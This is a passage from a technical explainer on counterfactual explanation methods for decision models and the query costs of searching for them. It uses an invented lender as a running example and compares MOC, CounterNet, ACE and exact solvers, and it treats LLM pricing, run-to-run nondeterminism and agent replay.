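Laugel and colleagues also used a model to tell handwritten 8s from 9s in 784-pixel images. No explanation changed more than 62 pixels, but the altered images weren't proper digits. In one example, a person would probably still read the altered 9 as a 9. They accept this because they want to explain the model whether or not it is right.

Random sampling becomes much less likely to find a flip as the number of factors grows. If the decision boundary is flat, an input twice as far from the original as the nearest flip lies beyond the boundary only if its direction is within 60° of the nearest flip's direction. A third of all directions meet this condition with two factors, about 1 in 17 with 10, about 1 in 36,000 with 58, and fewer than 1 in 10⁵⁰ with 784. Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 inputs per layer, so with a flat boundary and 58 factors, their sample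 at that distance would usually contain no flip. The search then has to move to layers far beyond the nearest flip before it finds anything. Restoring some factors to their original values afterwards reduces the number of changes but doesn't make the remaining ones smaller.

### Evolving a set of candidates

An evolutionary search keeps what it has learned from earlier samples. It makes random changes to a group of candidates, keeps the better ones, and repeats. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, use this approach in a method called MOC. They object to adding different aims into one expression, as the penalty search does, because it is hard to know in advance how much weight each should get. MOC instead measures every candidate in four ways:

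- how far the model's output is from the range the person wants
- how large the change is, averaged over all factors, where a number counts as a fraction of its range in the data and a changed category counts as 1
- how many factors have changed
- how far the candidate is from the nearest real example in the training data

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. MOC looks for candidates that no other candidate dominates. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, which describes a software package that includes MOC, set out the steps:

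1. Create 20 candidates. Each factor either keeps its original value or takes a random one, and factors that affect the score more on their own are more likely to start out changed.
2. Query the candidates and compute the four measures.
3. Pick parents and mix their values to make 20 new candidates. Then make random changes, shifting numbers a little, replacing categories with others, and flipping yes-or-no factors. Reset some factors to their original values so that the changes stay few.
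4. Pool the old and new candidates. Keep 20, starting with those that no other candidate dominates. When there are too many equally good ones, favour those that differ most from the rest.
5. Repeat for 175 rounds, then return every undominated candidate from any round.

The search only compares candidates and doesn't use gradients, so it works on a random forest as well as on a neural network. It can also change categorical features, given a rule for swapping one category for another. It needs the model's scores, because labels alone don't distinguish a candidate that nearly flips the decision from one that is far from flipping it. It also needs the training data to compute the fourth measure, and it makes about 3,500 queries at these settings.

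For the invented lender, suppose that incomes in the training data span £100,000 and years in work span 40, and that the only past applicant nearby had £35,000 and 5 years. Four candidates then compare as follows:

| Candidate | Shortfall in score | Size of change | Factors changed | Distance to real applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £40,000, 4 years | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0375 |
| £30,000, 6 years | 0 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.0375 |
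| £35,000, 5 years | 0 | 0.0375 | 2 | 0 |
| £30,000, 5 years | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.025 |

MOC would drop the £40,000 candidate because the one with 6 years in work dominates it. An applicant who could get a raise next month but would have to wait for more years in work would lose the option she wants. She could avoid this by setting MOC to keep years in work fixed. MOC would keep the bottom candidate, although the lender refuses it, because no other candidate makes such a small change.

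In the 2020 paper's credit example, a 22-year-old woman wanted to borrow 5,951 over 48 months to buy a radio or television. A model that was right only 64% of the time gave her a 41% chance of being a good risk. MOC returned 136 candidates, but only 82 reached the 50% target, even though the search penalised those that missed it. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% of them also reduced the amount. The shorter loan in all 82 is useful information about the model that a single counterfactual couldn't have provided.

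The fourth measure doesn't keep the candidates realistic either. *CountARFactuals* (2024) notes that MOC by default compares each candidate with only one real example, so a candidate can end up where there is hardly any data. One patient in the 2020 paper had a plasma glucose level of 120. Two of the six counterfactuals shown for her lowered this to about 3, which nobody could survive. They also reduced her past pregnancies from 11 to 6.35.

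In tests on ten datasets, Dandl and colleagues found that MOC's candidates dominated every counterfactual from DiCE. The comparison favoured MOC because it used the four measures that MOC optimises. Counterfactuals from Recourse, a method that works only on linear models, were dominated less often because many of them made smaller changes.

### Training a network to propose counterfactuals

All these methods start a new search for every person. Guo and colleagues' CounterNet instead trains a neural network to produce a counterfactual directly. In this network, an encoder compresses the input into a shorter list of numbers, a predictor uses this list to make the decision, and a generator uses the list and the predictor's internal result to produce the counterfactual. During training, the counterfactual goes back through the encoder and the predictor to check whether the decision flips.

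Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors, each averaged over the training data:

- (y − f(x))², the error in the prediction, where y is the correct answer
- (f(x) − (1 − f(x′)))², which is 0 when the counterfactual gets exactly the opposite output
- (x − x′)², the size of the change

The first two errors conflict. If x′ is very close to x, the second error pushes the network to give nearly identical inputs opposite outputs, which makes accurate prediction harder. Guo and colleagues prove that the gradients of the two errors then point in opposing directions. So for each batch of examples they update the network twice, first to improve the predictions and then to improve the counterfactuals.

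As Guo and colleagues write it, the second update also changes the weights behind the decision. CounterNet can therefore move the decision boundary to make its own explanations work, which none of the other methods can do. In their tests, this lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points on any of the six datasets. But because CounterNet changes the model as it learns to explain it, it can't explain a model that a lender already uses. The lender would have to replace its model with CounterNet's. A generator can be trained for a finished model, but the one that Guo and colleagues tested this way, VAE-CF, produced valid counterfactuals between 38% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset.

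Between 98.7% and 100% of CounterNet's proposed changes flipped the model's decision. That is good, but at the lower end 13 people in every 1,000 would receive a false explanation. The lender can catch these cases by querying the model once on each proposal, then run an ordinary search for the people affected. CounterNet's changes were smaller than those from Wachter and colleagues' method on four of the datasets and larger on two.

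CounterNet's main advantage is speed. Excluding training, it took about 1 millisecond or less per explanation on most of the datasets, while the penalty search took between 1 and 2 seconds. On the income prediction dataset, it saved about 1.4 seconds per explanation, so it would take roughly 2,500 explanations to make up for an extra hour of training. The extra training makes sense for a bank with many applicants, but not for an applicant with one refusal, who couldn't train the bank's model anyway.

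### Choosing a method

Dandl and colleagues (2025) compare MOC with two simpler methods that start from real people. WhatIf returns the most similar person in the data who got the other decision. NICE copies that person's values into the original input one at a time until the decision flips. Across six datasets, MOC generally changed fewer factors and stayed closer to the original input, while NICE's results were on average closer to the training data. WhatIf changed the most factors but was the fastest. Dandl and colleagues conclude that no existing method is best in every situation.

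The choice of method often depends on what the searcher can see. Of the four methods below, an applicant trying figures on the lender's website can use only Growing Spheres, and only if the website allows thousands of attempts. None of the four can show that no smaller change would flip the decision, because showing that requires an exact solver.

| Method | Access needed | Types of factor | What it guarantees | Results |
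| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty search | Scores and gradients | Numbers; categories need separate runs | Nothing; the result may stop just short of the boundary | One per starting point |
| Growing Spheres | Labels only | Numbers on a common scale | The result is valid | One per run |
| MOC | Scores and training data | Numbers and categories | No other candidate it tried dominates a result; some results may be invalid | Often dozens |
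| CounterNet | Control of the model's training | Numbers and categories | Nothing until a query confirms the flip | One per input |

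## How many reruns does a counterfactual cost?

An applicant who varies only her income can find the lender's threshold in seven queries, but a search over many factors can take tens of thousands. How much the number of queries matters depends on who runs the model. A bank with its own small model pays almost nothing for a query, while a bank that rents a model from another company may pay for each one. An applicant who uses the lender's website has to spend time typing in the figures for each query.

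### Letting a surrogate choose the next query

Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, designed a search for the rented model, where the bank sees only labels and each one costs money. Growing Spheres, which samples at random in ever wider layers, learns little from a refusal. ACE uses every label it has seen so far to decide where to query next:

1. Query some starting inputs (30 in most of the tests), drawn at random or taken from known data, and record the labels.
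2. Fit a surrogate to the labels. ACE uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the probability of approval for any untested input and also how uncertain that estimate is. It is surest close to inputs that ACE has already queried.
3. Use the surrogate to estimate the cost of candidates, which is d(x, x′) + λ|p − 0.5|, where p is the estimated probability of approval. ACE also penalises changes to many factors and rejects candidates that lie far from the data.
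4. Query the candidate with the highest expected improvement, add its label to the others, raise λ, and go back to step 2.
5. When the candidates stop moving, ask the surrogate about 8,000 inputs spread over the whole space, which takes no queries. Among those with p closest to 0.5, take the one nearest to the original input.

The term |p − 0.5| penalizes candidates for being away from the surrogate's estimate of the decision boundary, where p = 0.5. As in the penalty search, raising λ increases this penalty, so the candidates move towards the boundary.

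Expected improvement is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the lowest cost found so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the lowest cost so far is 12. One candidate almost certainly has a cost of 11, so its expected improvement is 1. Another is equally likely to have a cost of 6 or 16, so its expected improvement is half of 6, or 3. ACE queries the second, although both have an average cost of 11, because it may turn out much better and a bad result wastes only one query.

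A surrogate can't capture a feature of the model that doesn't show in any of its labels. If the lender also approved incomes from £33,000 to £36,000, ACE would probably miss that band unless one of its queries fell inside it. The input chosen in step 5 may also lie just on the wrong side of the real boundary. The published pseudocode can stop at an input that doesn't flip the decision, so anyone who reimplements ACE should query the model on the final input before reporting it.

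*BayCon* (2022) describes an earlier method that also uses a surrogate. BayCon's surrogate, usually a random forest, predicts how good a candidate is overall rather than the label the model will give it.

### A benchmark of query counts

Guerrero and Rojas compared ACE with BayCon, Growing Spheres and MOC, the evolutionary search. They trained random forests on eight datasets and ran each method 100 times, with different random seeds, on each of two inputs per dataset. They then ran each method once on each of 100 sampled inputs per dataset. These are the averages for the Diabetes dataset, which has eight numerical factors:

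| Method | Queries, one patient | Distance, same patient (raw units) | Distance, 100 patients (standardised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 71 | 34.09 | 2.46 |
| BayCon | 1,211 | 37.13 | 2.04 |
| MOC | 2,038 | 58.95 | 2.09 |
| Growing Spheres | 28,013 | 5.51 | 3.2 |

ACE consistently saves a large number of queries. It averaged between 54 and 78 queries on every input in the repeated tests, counting its 30 or so starting points.

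It is less clear whether ACE's counterfactuals are as good. For the patient in the middle columns, Growing Spheres found a change about a sixth the size of ACE's, which Guerrero and Rojas call "slightly better". But raw units are a poor measure, because one unit of plasma glucose counts as much as one pregnancy. A distance of about 5 could be five units of glucose, which is trivial, or five pregnancies. The last column divides each change by how widely that factor varies, and on that measure ACE does better than Growing Spheres on average.

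BayCon and MOC found closer counterfactuals than ACE on the same 100 patients, though. ACE didn't have the smallest average standardised distance on any of the four datasets with only numerical factors. On the one about blood donors, BayCon's changes were less than half the size of ACE's (0.82 against 1.83). ACE's rule against candidates far from the data may explain some of this gap, since its counterfactuals were more typical of the data than BayCon's.

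Guerrero and Rojas also combine their measures into a single score, where lower is better, and ACE comes first on most datasets. The query count has the largest weight, 0.35, against 0.25 for distance. On the first Diabetes patient, ACE scores 0.24 and Growing Spheres 0.38, but 0.35 of that 0.38 comes from queries. Without the query term, Growing Spheres would rank first by a wide margin. The score also hardly separates the other methods on queries, because it measures each count as a fraction of the range from best to worst. BayCon used 17 times as many queries as ACE, but this added only about 0.01 to its score because Growing Spheres had stretched the range to 28,013.

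That figure also depends on a setting, the number of inputs drawn per layer. Laugel and colleagues drew 10,000 in their own experiments. In the benchmark, Growing Spheres used exactly 1,005 queries in all 100 runs of several tests, which suggests layers of 1,000. On one set of noughts-and-crosses positions, it found no flip in any run and stopped after 1,000,001 queries each time, apparently because it hit a cap. Drawing fewer inputs per layer would reduce the count but might miss nearby flips.

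ACE does worse with some categorical factors. On a credit dataset, BayCon found a counterfactual one unit away in every run, while ACE's averaged 7.48 units away for one applicant and 6.11 for the other. This may be because ACE numbers the categories and, in the published code, tries only the whole numbers on either side of a fractional value. For a factor such as the purpose of a loan, the result can therefore depend on the order of the list of purposes.

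All these queries were made to random forests on a laptop, where each takes a tiny fraction of a second. ACE must also refit its surrogate and run an optimiser before each new query. Guerrero and Rojas give no running times, but a lender with its own random forest might well get an answer sooner from a method that makes more queries.

### Turning queries into money

The balance changes if the model is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and that companies often rent by the token (a word or a piece of one). According to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the company charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose that an application with its instructions comes to 1,500 tokens and the decision with a short reason to 100. One query then costs

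> 1,500 × $4/1,000,000 + 100 × $20/1,000,000 = $0.006 + $0.002 = $0.008

At that price, the four query counts in the table come to:

| Method | Queries | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACE | 71 | $0.57 |
| BayCon | 1,211 | $9.69 |
| MOC | 2,038 | $16.30 |
| Growing Spheres | 28,013 | $224 |

This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that these methods would need the same number of queries on a language model. A bank that explains 10,000 refusals a year would pay about $5,700 with ACE and $2.2 million with Growing Spheres, a saving worth having. For a single disputed refusal, the difference between ACE and BayCon is about $9, less than the cost of an hour of staff time.

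The cost depends as much on the length of the answer as on the number of queries. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it decides and the provider charges for them as output, a query costs $0.028, three and a half times as much as it would without the reasoning.

Every query in a search repeats the same instructions, so a seller can store its processing of them (a cache) and charge less to reuse it. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. If 1,200 of the 1,500 tokens are instructions, a query costs about $0.0034, less than half the full price, excluding any storage charge. The discount applies only to text before the first difference between queries, so the applicant's details should come last.

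Some searches can also send many queries at once. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026), a software vendor's guide to the previous model, describes a batch service that halves the token prices. Batches suit Growing Spheres, which can send a whole layer at once, but not a search that needs each answer before choosing the next query. ACE can send its 30 starting points together, but then makes about 41 queries one after another. If each takes five seconds, ACE needs three and a half minutes. Growing Spheres with layers of 1,000 would take roughly as long but cost almost 400 times as much.

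Even binary search can be made faster by running more queries in parallel. With ten queries at once, the applicant can cut her range into 11 parts instead of two. Two rounds narrow the range from £30,000 to £248, which is within her tolerance of £250. This takes 20 queries in total, compared with seven when she runs them one at a time.

Query limits rule out some methods. At 60 queries a minute, Growing Spheres would need almost eight hours. If the lender's website allowed ten attempts a day, ACE would take eight days and Growing Spheres more than seven years.

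### Reruns of long tasks

Some decisions come after many steps by an agent, a language model that calls tools such as searches and databases and continues working with the results. Suppose an agent makes 100 model calls while investigating a loan application. Each call reads 95,000 tokens from the cache and 5,000 new ones, and writes 1,000. At the same prices, a run costs $1.90 for cache reads, $2 for new input and $2 for output, or $5.90 in total. A binary search with seven queries would then cost about $41, ACE's 71 queries about $420, and the 28,013 queries of Growing Spheres about $165,000.

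A rerun can sometimes start partway through. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that records every model call and tool call. To go back to an earlier point, it reuses the recorded answers instead of calling the model or the tools again, and restores the files to how they were. Everything after that point runs live. If the factor to change first enters the work at call 80, the searcher has to rerun only the last 20 or so calls, but if it is on the first page of the application, she has to repeat the whole run.

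Falling prices will help less if the reruns need the best available model. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated from prices between April 2024 and November 2025 that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of knowledge, mathematics or programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even as computation gets cheaper. If its price falls to a tenth but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one of its models on a set of puzzles. At that price, seven queries would cost about $21,000.

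Prices have fallen mostly because new models are cheaper, but a searcher can't switch to a new model, because the rerun has to use the one that made the decision. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a company changed the price of an existing proprietary model. They also saw some prices rise when cheap providers stopped offering old models. Even if the lender switches to a cheaper model for new decisions, explaining the old model's refusals will probably cost as much as before.

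### When the same input gets different answers

All these counts assume that one query is enough to learn the model's decision on an input. For a language model, it often isn't, because the decision can change between runs on the same input. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) gave agents 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions and had them escalate, dismiss or investigate each one. An agent built on Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, reached the same decision in all three runs on 72% of the alerts. A small model run locally with a fixed seed repeated its decision in all eight runs on every alert.

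Some of these changes may not come from the model's reasoning. When the software couldn't find an allowed decision in the agent's answer, it recorded "investigate", and the records don't show which decisions were filled in this way. A badly formatted answer could therefore look like a changed decision.

Random changes in the model's decision are particularly harmful in a search for the smallest flip. Suppose a model refuses an applicant 90% of the time and approves her 10% of the time, even if her income changes by a few hundred pounds. Growing Spheres draws 1,000 inputs from a small ball around hers and gets about 100 approvals by chance. Since any approval is taken to mean that the boundary is nearer, it halves the ball's radius and draws again, with the same result, and would go on shrinking the ball forever. Other methods run the same risk, because the more tiny changes they try, the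 more likely one of them is to flip the decision by chance.

The remedy is to run the model several times on each input and take the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a number of runs that is always enough. If one of two decisions occurs with probability p above one half, and the runs are independent, then after n runs

> chance of the wrong majority ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

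For p = 0.7, the exponent is −0.08n, and 38 runs bring the chance of error below 5%. An exact calculation for 0.7 gives only 17 runs; the inequality gives more because it has to hold for every p. But the searcher doesn't know p beforehand, so she has to plan for the smallest margin she cares about.

The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the margin, p − ½. A decision that occurs in 60% of runs needs 150, and one that occurs in 51% needs almost 15,000. Margins are smallest near the decision boundary, which is where a search for the smallest change spends most of its queries. Suppose that the lender's decisions become random, with a 50% chance of approval at £40,000 that changes by 5 percentage points for every £1,000. The seven steps of the earlier binary search would then need this many runs:

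| Income | Chance of approval | Runs for at most 5% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £45,000 | 75% | 24 |
| £37,500 | 37.5% | 96 |
| £41,250 | 56.3% | 384 |
| £39,375 | 46.9% | 1,534 |
| £40,312.50 | 51.6% | 6,136 |
| £39,843.75 | 49.2% | 24,542 |
| £40,078.13 | 50.4% | 98,165 |

The total is about 131,000 runs, or $1,047 at $0.008 each, and the last step accounts for three quarters of that. The result would be useless to the applicant, because an income of £40,078.13 gives her barely better than an even chance of approval. A target of £48,000 would be more useful, since she would be approved nine times in ten, and ten runs are enough to identify the majority decision.

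A single refusal may also be due to chance. If the lender approves her unchanged application in 70% of runs, her best option is to ask for another run. The search for a counterfactual should therefore start with several reruns of the original input.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then usually picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. With temperature zero or a fixed seed for the random numbers, one might expect reruns on the same input to give identical answers.

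Rented models often give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order can depend on which other customers' requests the hardware is processing. When the two most probable tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may then differ. *GYROval* (2026) reports a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different texts. With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 were identical.

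Eighty different texts could all contain the same decision. Rounding matters most when the model is undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of hardware and found that they varied significantly between runs when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, but hardly varied when they were close to 0 or 1.

Searching at temperature zero takes far fewer reruns, but it explains the system at a setting the lender doesn't use. If the lender's system normally picks tokens at random and approves an application 51% of the time, it might approve the same application in nearly every run at temperature zero. The search is still a reasonable way to find candidate counterfactuals, which the searcher can then test at the lender's own settings.

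### Restoring the system for a rerun

Even with many runs per input, the comparison works only if everything except the changed factor stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a seed can't keep a web page or a database row from changing. An agent may look up the applicant's credit record, today's interest rate and the lender's current policy. If the rate falls between the two runs, that may flip the decision, and the searcher could wrongly attribute the flip to the applicant's higher income.

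The model may change too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that companies sometimes replace the model behind a name without telling customers, and that OpenAI returns a "fingerprint" with its answers that helps customers notice. The fingerprint doesn't give them access to the old model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, treats a rerun of a rented model a month later as a new experiment and doesn't guarantee that it will reproduce the original answers exactly.

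Recording everything in the original run solves part of the problem. According to *Repair or Resample?* (2026), an exact replay requires the same task, code and settings, and the software around the model has to behave the same way each time. The record has to include every model answer, tool result and outside input that affected the run, and the replay may use a recorded answer only when the request matches the original. The model doesn't have to give the same answers each time, since the replay reads them from the record.

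A counterfactual has to change something in the original run, so an exact replay is not enough. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that runs new code at chosen points and takes everything else from the recorded run. When the tool replayed six recorded failures without changes, each came out the same in all 20 repetitions, without any calls to the model. For the lender, the searcher could rerun the model with a higher income and take the credit record and interest rate from the original run.

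This works until the agent requests something that isn't in the record. If the changed factor is the applicant's employer, the agent looks up the new employer, and there is no recorded answer because the original run never included that lookup. Khatchadourian concludes that stored answers aren't enough and that the experimenter also needs a rule for requests that don't match any of them. A frozen copy of the whole database could supply the missing answer, but only if someone saved it at the time of the original run. Otherwise, the searcher can query today's database, but then the database has changed as well as the employer.

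Some tools also change the world when the agent uses them. A support agent that issues a refund can't issue it again for every query, and an application that triggers a credit check may leave a record on the applicant's file that affects her next attempt. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) excludes tools with such effects and demonstrates its method with simulated tools. The method restores the agent's state at a chosen step, makes a change there and reruns the remaining steps many times, which gives a range of outcomes with confidence intervals.

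It can also rerun the step unchanged to show how often the outcome differs by chance. A searcher who can't freeze everything can use the same control. She alternates runs of the original input with runs of the counterfactual, so that a new interest rate or a replaced model affects both equally. If the original input now gets approved as often as the counterfactual, the factor she changed didn't cause the flip.

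## Can a search guarantee that its change is the smallest?

A search with label-only access usually can't guarantee that its change is the smallest. Suppose an application has 20 yes-or-no factors, which makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications. The lender approves exactly one of them, and the refusals don't help locate it. An applicant who has tried a million applications and been refused every time still doesn't know whether the lender would approve one of the rest. In the worst case, she has to try nearly all of them. Each extra factor doubles the number, so trying every combination of 40 factors would take about 35 years at a thousand queries a second.

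Even when a flip is easy to find, showing that no smaller change works can take many queries. If a counterfactual changes 3 of 20 factors, proving that it is the smallest means ruling out every change to one or two factors, which takes 20 + 190 = 210 queries. If it changes 10 factors, there are 431,909 smaller changes to rule out. Brute force can therefore work for short changes, but it quickly becomes impractical for longer ones. If a factor can take any value on a continuous scale, no number of queries is enough, because the model could always approve a narrow band between two tested values.

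### Valid, locally minimal and smallest

Suppose a lender makes four checks, each of which accepts either of two documents:

| Check | Documents accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Address | bank statement or utility bill |
| Income | bank statement or payslip |
| Rent | bank statement or landlord's letter |
| Savings | bank statement or savings certificate |

An applicant sends no documents and the lender refuses. Adding all five documents is a valid counterfactual. Adding the four documents other than the bank statement is locally minimal, meaning that no smaller part of that change would flip the decision. But the smallest change is to add only the bank statement.

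A search such as ddmin, which only drops unnecessary changes, will settle on those four if it drops the bank statement first.

### What monotonicity can and can't do

The lender with five documents is monotone, because an extra document never turns an approval into a refusal. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) shows that a searcher who knows this can find a locally minimal set of factors with about two queries per factor. The algorithm runs the model once with every factor at its lowest value and once with every factor at its highest. If the outputs differ, it restores the factors to their original values one at a time, in both versions. If restoring a factor makes the two outputs the same, a flip is no longer possible, so the algorithm lets that factor vary again and adds it to the explanation.

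In their example, a model gives students a grade based on a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional project. The score is the higher of the project mark and 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, and an A needs at least 9. One student has 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project. With the quiz fixed at 10, the grade can still range from E to A. Once the exam is also fixed at 10, the score can't fall below 9, so the exam must be left free to vary. The other two factors can keep their original values. The explanation is that a lower exam mark could have changed the grade. If the algorithm had fixed the exam before the quiz, it would have returned the quiz instead.

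The order can also affect the size of the answer. For the lender with five documents, the search ends with the set of four if it restores the bank statement to "missing" first, but with only the bank statement if it does so last.

Finding the smallest set can be hard even when the model is monotone. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) construct such models in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*. One has 20 yes-or-no factors, all "no" in the original input. It approves any application with at least 11 "yes" answers, plus one secret combination of exactly 10. Changing any 11 factors flips the output, so finding a valid counterfactual takes one query. But there are 184,756 combinations of 10, so a searcher needs about 92,000 queries for an even chance of finding the secret one. Almost every set of 11 is also locally minimal, so checking its subsets wouldn't reveal that a smaller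 set exists.

The search gets cheaper if few factors matter at any one point. Blanc and colleagues measure this with the model's sensitivity. For each possible input, count the factors that could flip the output by changing alone, and take the largest count over all inputs. For the lender with five documents, the sensitivity is 4. Write S for the sensitivity, d for the number of factors and Δ for the number of changes in the smallest counterfactual. Their algorithm finds the smallest counterfactuals of a monotone model, with high probability, in

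> S^O(Δ) × log d queries

where O(Δ) means at most some constant times Δ. Testing all single changes, then all pairs and so on takes d^O(Δ) queries, which is much worse when the model has thousands of factors but a low sensitivity.

The algorithm gets this saving by treating the model as a decision tree, in which each question about a single factor leads to another question or to a decision. Any model with yes-or-no factors can be represented this way, but the full tree can be enormous, so the algorithm works out only the original input's path and the paths close to it. If changing one factor flips the output, that factor must be on the original path, since otherwise the changed input would follow the same path to the same decision. To find pairs of factors that flip the output together, the algorithm changes each factor on the original path in turn, follows the new path and looks for a second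 factor there.

The saving is greatest when only one factor out of a million matters. Changing half the factors at a time then finds it in about 20 queries. Blanc and colleagues prove that any search that changes one factor of an earlier query at a time needs a number of queries proportional to the number of factors. Their results are theoretical, and because of the constant in the exponent, the formula doesn't give a query count for a particular lender. The searcher also has to know that the model is monotone, which an applicant can't establish from only a few decisions.

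### Models with easy exact answers

Someone who can see the model's rule can sometimes prove a minimum without running any queries. For a linear model whose factors can take any value, the smallest distance has a formula. If distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, it is

> |score| ÷ largest weight

where the score is measured from the decision boundary and a weight is the number of points that one unit of change adds or removes. For the invented lender, with £1,000 and one year each counting as one unit, the largest weight is 0.5. The applicant is 1 point short, so the smallest distance is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, or two more years in work. No change can do better, because a unit of change never adds more than 0.5 points. This rules out every closer application at once, including all those that nobody has tested.

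For straight-line distance, the divisor is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The change of £385 and 1.92 years found earlier therefore has a distance of 1 ÷ √(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 1.96.

When a linear model's factors are yes-or-no, flipping the most helpful ones first gives the fewest changes. SEDC does this when it deletes words. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the same method for a perceptron, which adds up weighted factors and compares the total with a threshold.

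A decision tree is also easy, because each path to a decision is a list of conditions. Suppose a lender uses a small tree with three paths to approval. For the applicant with £30,000 and 4 years in work, the cheapest way onto each path is to change only the factors that fail its conditions, by just enough to meet them:

| Path to approval | Change needed | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income at least £40,000, at least 3 years | £10,000 more | 10 |
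| Income under £40,000, at least 8 years | 4 more years | 4 |
| Income £34,000 to £39,999, 5 to 7 years | £4,000 and 1 more year | 5 |

Four more years is the smallest change, since every approved application follows one of these paths. The work grows only with the number of paths. A random forest is harder because an input follows a path through every tree. With 100 trees and 10 paths in each, there are up to 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of paths, although many include contradictory paths that no single input could follow.

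### How exact solvers work

For more complicated models, a solver can search the model's rule instead of testing one input at a time. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, present a method called MACE, which translates the model into a logical formula. For a decision tree, the formula lists the conditions on each path and the resulting decision. For a neural network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, each unit becomes a choice:

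> (output = input and input ≥ 0) or (output = 0 and input < 0)

MACE adds two requirements, that the model gives the other decision and that the distance from the original input is at most δ. It passes the whole formula to a program called an SMT solver, which either returns an input that meets all the requirements or proves that none exists. MACE then bisects on δ. For the invented lender, with the smallest distance known to be between 0 and 8, it would go like this:

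| Is there a counterfactual within this distance? | Answer | Range for the smallest distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | yes | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | yes | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | no | 1 to 2 |
| 1.5 | no | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1.75 | no | 1.75 to 2 |

Bisecting on distance can't miss a band of approvals, as bisecting on income can, because any counterfactual within 2 units is also within 4. If incomes from £33,000 to £36,000 were approved, the solver would return "yes" as soon as the distance limit δ was large enough to reach that band.

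Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on three datasets about income, credit and criminal risk, with three distance functions. At the finest setting, which would take about 17 bisections, the average time per person was:

| Model | Fastest combination | Slowest combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.7 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Decision tree | 9 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Random forest | 17 seconds | 108 seconds |
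| Neural network | 100 seconds | 44,470 seconds |

The last figure is more than 12 hours, although the paper's text gives three hours as the maximum. The network had only two hidden layers of 10 units. Each of the 20 units is either on or off, so there are up to 1,048,576 on/off patterns, and the network is linear within each one. A solver can rule out many patterns at once, but the search may still take a lot of computation.

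MACE is useful because it shows how much larger than necessary other methods' changes are. Its changes were on average 21% to 75% smaller than those of the rival methods, depending on the dataset. One rival returned the nearest person in the data who had received the other decision, a method that is easy to improve on.

Mixed-integer programming is another exact approach. It minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints and restricts some variables to whole numbers, so a factor such as home ownership can be 0 or 1 but never 0.3. According to Blanc and colleagues, Russell and, separately, Ustun, Spangher and Liu used it in 2019 to find counterfactuals for linear models.

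Linear models need a solver when the changes have different costs and can't be made in part. Suppose an applicant is 1 point short. A course would cost her £400 and add 0.8 points, while clearing an old debt would cost £600 and add 1 point. The course costs less per point, so a greedy search picks it first and then has to include clearing the debt as well, for a total of £1,000, when clearing the debt alone would have been enough.

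A solver first allows fractional changes. The cheapest option is then the whole course and a fifth of the debt, which costs £520, so no solution made of whole changes can cost less. The solver then splits the problem by whether she clears the debt. She can't reach 1 point without clearing it, and clearing it is enough on its own, at £600. These two cases cover every possibility, so £600 is the minimum. With more changes to choose from, the solver keeps splitting and drops any case whose lower limit is above the cost of the best solution found so far.

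An exact solver guarantees the smallest change only for the problem as it was encoded. In Karimi and colleagues' tests on logistic regression, MACE's changes were 5% to 42% smaller than those of Ustun and colleagues' software under the sum-of-changes distance. Two exact solvers given the same problem would find changes of the same size. The results probably differed because Ustun and colleagues' software didn't support all the types of factor in the data, so Karimi and colleagues had to round its results.

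Both approaches need the model's weights or rules, so an applicant on the lender's website can't use either. The company that owns the model can use them, but it should still run the model once on the result, in case the encoding differs from the program that makes the decisions.

### Why some models are hard

An exact solver may take hours on a tiny network because the problem itself is hard. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, by Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), collects what researchers have proved about different models. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Doubling the size then multiplies the time by at most a constant, whereas one extra factor can double the time of a brute-force search.

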